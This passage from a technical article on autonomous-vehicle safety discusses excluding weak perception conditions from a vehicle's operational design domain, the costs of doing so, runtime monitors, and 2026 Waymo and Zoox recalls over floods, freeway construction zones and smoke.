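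Assuming that pedestrians are hidden independently of one another makes the figure too high, because hidden pedestrians tend to cluster behind rows of parked cars. Suppose instead that 40% of pedestrians are hidden in about a quarter of scenes and 5% in the rest, which also averages 14%. With ten pedestrians per scene, 55% of scenes would still contain a hidden one. A trip passes through many scenes, so almost every city trip would meet the condition.

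Excluding streets with parked cars instead would remove much of a city and would still leave people hidden behind buses, hedges and each other.

Dark clothing and dark skin don't even have a convincing substitute of this kind. People wear dark coats everywhere, perhaps more often in winter, but excluding winter would be absurd. Avoiding districts where many residents have dark skin would deny those residents the service, and the detector would be just as likely to miss people with dark skin elsewhere. If the detector misses them more often than other people, the developer has to fix the system.

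Retraining is the obvious first step. One practitioner told Habibullah and colleagues that when a model does badly in part of its ODD, such as at night or in snow, the team can select more samples from those conditions. But more data isn't guaranteed to fix the problem. In the bicycle experiment, the large improvement after fine-tuning may have come mostly from a higher learning rate.

Another sensor can help if it fails for different reasons. A thermal camera responds to heat instead of visible colour, so dark clothing should affect it much less. But ordinary cameras and LiDAR can't see through a parked van, and both sensors in the comparison by Cao and colleagues missed most distant pedestrians with few LiDAR points.

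Driving more slowly can prevent a collision even when the detector doesn't improve. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 12 metres ahead, and the car takes half a second to react before braking at 7 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, the car stops after about 9 metres. From 50 km/h, it would need 21 metres, so it hits the pedestrian at about 40 km/h. An operator can set a lower speed limit on every mapped street with parked cars and still complete the trip. A slice that can't be excluded from the operating domain can therefore still justify a restriction, provided the restriction is defined by the street and not by the hidden pedestrian.

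### What an exclusion gains and costs

For a condition that does pass the first three tests, the engineer can estimate what excluding it would achieve. Let $c$ be the share of driving in the condition, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the miss rates inside and outside it. The membership test catches a share $s$ of driving in the condition and wrongly fires in a share $f$ of other driving. Assuming pedestrians are equally common in both, the remaining miss rate and the lost service are

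$$m' = \frac{c(1-s)\,m_1 + (1-c)(1-f)\,m_0}{c(1-s) + (1-c)(1-f)}, \qquad \text{lost service} = cs + (1-c)f$$

Suppose rain at night makes up 8% of driving, and the detector misses 15% of pedestrians in those conditions and 4% in all others. The overall miss rate is then 4.9%. The table shows the effect of excluding rainy nights using membership tests of different quality.

| Driving in the condition caught | Other driving wrongly stopped | Remaining miss rate | Lost service |
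|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.0% | 8% |
| 80% | 5% | 4.2% | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 80% | 20% | 4.2% | 25% |

As the false alarm rate rises, false alarms soon account for most of the lost service, because ordinary driving is so much more common than the condition. In the second row, 4.6 of the 11 percentage points of lost service come from driving outside the condition. At a false alarm rate of 20%, 18 of 25 points do, and the miss rate is hardly different.

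In the second row, a pedestrian who meets the vehicle on a rainy night still has a 15% chance of being missed if the test fails to trigger, even though the result looks good. The average changes little either way because the condition is uncommon.

The calculation also assumes that the test catches easy and hard cases equally often. A test that relies on the same camera as the detector may fail in the heaviest rain, where the detector also does worst. If the test catches 80% of night rain and the detector misses 30% of pedestrians in the rest, the remaining miss rate is 4.5% instead of 4.2%, which removes about 40% of the expected benefit. The engineer should therefore measure the detector's miss rate in the driving that the test lets through, as well as the share of the condition that the test catches.

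### Defining the domain from data

Engineers usually write an ODD early in development, from expert knowledge. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving it afterwards from records of the conditions in which a system has operated. Each record is a list of numbers, such as speed and altitude. The method works as follows:

1. It sets some records aside and turns each of the others into an anchor point.
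2. It gives every anchor an affinity function, which is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The function is wider where anchors lie close together.
3. It combines these functions into one affinity for any new condition.
4. If some records are known to lie outside the domain, it narrows the functions that contribute most at those points until the affinity there is below a set limit.
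5. It uses the records set aside in step 1 to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes at most a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%.

For a condition $x$ and anchor $x_i$, the affinity and the combined affinity are

$$\alpha_i(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{(x_k - x_{ik})^2}{\sigma_{ik}}\right), \qquad \alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1-\alpha_i(x)\big)$$

where $\sigma_{ik}$ sets how far anchor $i$ reaches along parameter $k$. If a new condition has an affinity of 0.6 to one anchor and 0.5 to another, the combined affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. It can therefore count as inside the domain even if neither anchor would be enough alone.

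Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two components of an aircraft collision avoidance system whose true domains were known. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of valid records, over 99% of the test conditions it accepted were inside the domain. But it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the vertical component and 46% for the horizontal one, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain. The 10% guarantee applies only to new conditions that resemble the records.

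The method is much better at leaving out gaps than the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. In another test, a region was removed from the vertical component's domain. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of new points from that region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it also had examples of the excluded region.

The main limitation for slice discovery, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the result shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. If a fleet has driven thousands of hours in rain at night, the method will place night rain well inside the domain, no matter how many pedestrians the detector missed in those conditions. It excludes a bad condition only if the data lack it or someone marks it as outside the domain.

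A confirmed slice could supply those marks, although Christensen and colleagues didn't test this. The engineer would have to mark all records from the condition, including those in which the detector succeeded. Marking only the failures would exclude just a small region around each one from the operating domain, which is equivalent to using the trivial slice of all known errors.

### When the model's limits don't match the written ones

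In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid raise a more basic objection to ODDs written by people. A machine learning model processes arrays of numbers, so the conditions that cause it to fail may differ from those that people find hard. A particular model might handle fog well but fail because of something no driver would notice. Refining the human description and collecting more data may then fill a few gaps but create false confidence about the rest.

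One proposal is to design the model for a human-written operating domain, then examine the model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would use the result to plan safeguards and monitors, and would retrain only if a gap was serious and they had no better way to deal with it.

The argument is plausible, but it comes from a short position paper without an experiment. Its examples are a detector that labelled street art as a bus and the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, where an automated test vehicle kept changing its classification of a woman pushing a bicycle before it hit and killed her. These examples show that a mismatch can occur but don't establish how often. Measured slices provide better evidence. For example, Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often miss pedestrians whose legs are together, a condition that an ODD author would be unlikely to list.

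The same example shows that finding the model's real limits may not produce a better ODD, because leg position, like occlusion, fails the first test for an exclusion. Ryan and McDermid acknowledge that translating a model's internal representation into real-world terms is a substantial challenge, and are unsure how feasible their approach is.

Dario and colleagues offer a way to separate the two kinds of limit. They distinguish three kinds of runtime monitor:

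- An ODD monitor checks whether the vehicle is in the conditions it was designed for.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether an input differs from the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor tries to recognise inputs on which this particular model will fail.

A pedestrian behind a parked car on a dry afternoon is inside the ODD and probably resembles many training images, yet the model may still fail. Only the out-of-model-scope monitor is designed for that case. It might look for unusual activity inside the network, or for an object that disappears between frames. It can make the vehicle slow down briefly, which is more practical than ending the trip. But it has to predict the detector's mistakes from the detector's own inputs or internal activity, so both may fail at the same time, and engineers have to measure how often this happens.

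An engineer can use the written operational design domain (ODD) to exclude conditions that the vehicle can avoid, and use monitors for conditions where the model is weak but that the vehicle will inevitably encounter. The written ODD can also exclude too much. If the miss rate is the same in fog as in clear weather, excluding fog reduces service without changing the average miss rate.

### Floods, freeways and smoke in 2026

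Three recalls of driverless taxis in the United States show how exclusions work in practice. Incidents on the road revealed the problems, and none of the recall reports mentions slice discovery. Some of the failures involved the vehicle's decisions as well as its perception. The reports are the companies' own accounts to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator.

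Flooding is the clearest example of an exclusion. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo vehicle that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. It detected the water, slowed down and carried on. The same day, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions that raised the risk of encountering a flooded, higher-speed road.

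Waymo excluded times and places where flooding was more likely, rather than only telling its vehicles to avoid flooded roads, which would have depended on judging the water correctly on arrival. This rules out some dry roads, but the operator can apply the exclusion before a vehicle gets near the water.

Freeway construction zones were harder to exclude. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times on two days in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its vehicles handled closures. On May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began updating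 the software on June 16 and began resuming service on June 25.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, citing recurring entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service nationwide, and its interim remedy for the new recall is to keep the cars off freeways.

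"Freeway" easily passes the first three tests because any map records that road type, but it is far broader than the problem. If 20% of a fleet's driving is on freeways and closed lanes affect 1% of that, excluding freeways removes 20% of all driving to avoid a condition found in 0.2% of it. Excluding only construction zones would remove much less, but it requires recognising those zones, which is part of what the software had failed to do.

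Waymo's June remedy included an intermediate measure, operational changes to better identify planned construction zones. These changes don't require the vehicle to recognise the cones, but they can cover only announced closures. They would not help with a traffic break, in which a police car weaves across the lanes to hold traffic back. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a Waymo vehicle that tried to pass such a break on November 6.

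The pause suspended freeway trips in five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, though other reports count 15 operating areas in total. Surface-street service continued, so some passengers could still make the same trip more slowly.

Even when an excluded area is mapped, the operator needs a plan for a vehicle that ends up inside it. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what happens if police divert a vehicle onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. Stopping at the ramp could block the diversion, but continuing would put the vehicle in the condition its operator wanted to avoid.

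Smoke, by contrast, is easy to name but hard to recognise. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes a June 20 incident in which an empty vehicle from Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The vehicle braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a remote worker. Firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes only after that.

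An ODD rule against driving in heavy smoke would not have prevented this, because the recalled software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke. As an interim measure, Zoox strengthened its existing procedures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software to all 105 affected vehicles on July 15. The procedures can work even if a vehicle doesn't recognise smoke, but only once the operator knows about the fire.

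California's 2026 rules give emergency officials a way to pass on that information. Officials can notify companies of a temporary zone that driverless vehicles must not enter and must leave if already inside, Sierra Daily News reports. The rules don't apply in Las Vegas, where the Zoox incident happened, and they might not have helped there anyway, because the vehicle arrived before the firefighters had put out cones.

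Zoox told the regulator that it had experienced no other event of this kind. A single event is enough to justify a precaution but not to estimate a miss rate for smoke. The company would need recordings from many smoky scenes, or controlled tests with artificial smoke, to show that driving outside smoke is safer or that the new software works.

### Testing an exclusion again after retraining

Whether a slice can be excluded depends on how two miss rates compare, and retraining can change both. The table continues the example of rain at night, which makes up 8% of driving.

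| | Miss rate in night rain | Miss rate elsewhere | Overall, no exclusion | Overall, perfect exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 15% | 4% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Night rain improves | 5% | 4% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Night rain improves, the rest gets worse | 5% | 6% | 5.9% | 6.0% |

In the second row, the exclusion still removes 8% of service but lowers the miss rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. In the third, it keeps the vehicle out of the condition where the detector now performs best. The third row is plausible because fine-tuning a bear classifier on one slice lowered its accuracy on unrelated slices in the test by Chen, Zhao and Xu.

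Ryan and McDermid draw the same conclusion for the whole system. If an update substantially changes the conditions in which a model works, the safety measures around it need updating too, sometimes including the system's design. They recommend limiting how much each update can change the model's real domain, which would also limit how much engineers must retest.

Updating the detector may also mean measuring the membership test again. An update does not affect a rain sensor, but it changes how a test works if the test uses the detector's confidence scores or internal features. The test's catch rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 5% would then apply only to the old version.

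Before lifting an exclusion, a developer needs more evidence than a better result on the recordings that revealed the weakness, because it has probably used those recordings to guide the repair. It needs new drives in the excluded condition, which its driverless fleet no longer provides. Waymo, for example, kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel after it stopped its driverless service there. According to Potter, the California DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it allows driverless service on freeways again.

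The amount of new data matters too. If the retrained detector misses 15 of 300 pedestrians in night rain, its measured miss rate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 8%. That rules out the old rate of 15%, but not a rate of 8%, which is twice the rate measured elsewhere. The interval would be wider if the 300 pedestrians came from only a few drives.

An exclusion can also become outdated without any change to the model. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which appeared on streets after many detection datasets had been collected, so detectors would generally classify their riders as pedestrians. If scooters became common on one type of road, a detector could develop a new weakness there. ISO 21448 requires developers to keep monitoring vehicles in operation for new risks of this kind.
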